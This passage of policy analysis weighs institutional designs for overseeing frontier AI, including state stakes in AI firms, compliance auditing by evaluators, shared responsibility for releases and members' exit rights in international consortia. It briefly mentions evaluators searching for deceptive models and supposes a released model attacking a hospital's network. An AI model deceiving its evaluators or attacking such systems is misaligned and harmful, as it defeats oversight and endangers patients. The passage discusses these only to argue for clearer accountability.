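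Mixed ownership can also give one body conflicting jobs. In Forethought's plan, the countries that vote on whether to deploy a model would also profit from deploying it. A government that bought a large stake in the AGI company Bostrom describes would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a product. Having separate agencies hold the shares and approve models would help, but the same ministers would probably oversee both.

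Outside evaluators could face a milder version of this problem. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, proposes that AI developers commit at least 75 percent of their computing power to serving customers and researchers. The evaluators already working inside the companies would check that they comply. Developers have pledged $2.4 billion in compute to the Genesis Mission, so asking them to do more for science isn't far-fetched. But auditing chip use would leave the evaluators less time to look for deceptive models.

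When several organizations share a task, the result may be no one's responsibility. Suppose a company trains a model in a government facility, a non-profit tests it and an agency approves its release. If the model then attacks a hospital's network, the company can point to the approval, the agency to the tests, and the testers to the limits on their access. Similarly, no single contractor in Strategic Computing was responsible for making its parts work together. The simplest remedy is to name one official who can stop a release and must explain the decision publicly afterwards.

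SEMATECH's members were also protected because any of them could leave on two years' notice. Three left, and by 1994 a fourth had reserved the right to. Leaving would be much harder under the Intelsat plan. A country that withdrew and trained its own frontier model without permission would lose access to AI-related trade, so dissatisfied members would have to rely almost entirely on their votes.
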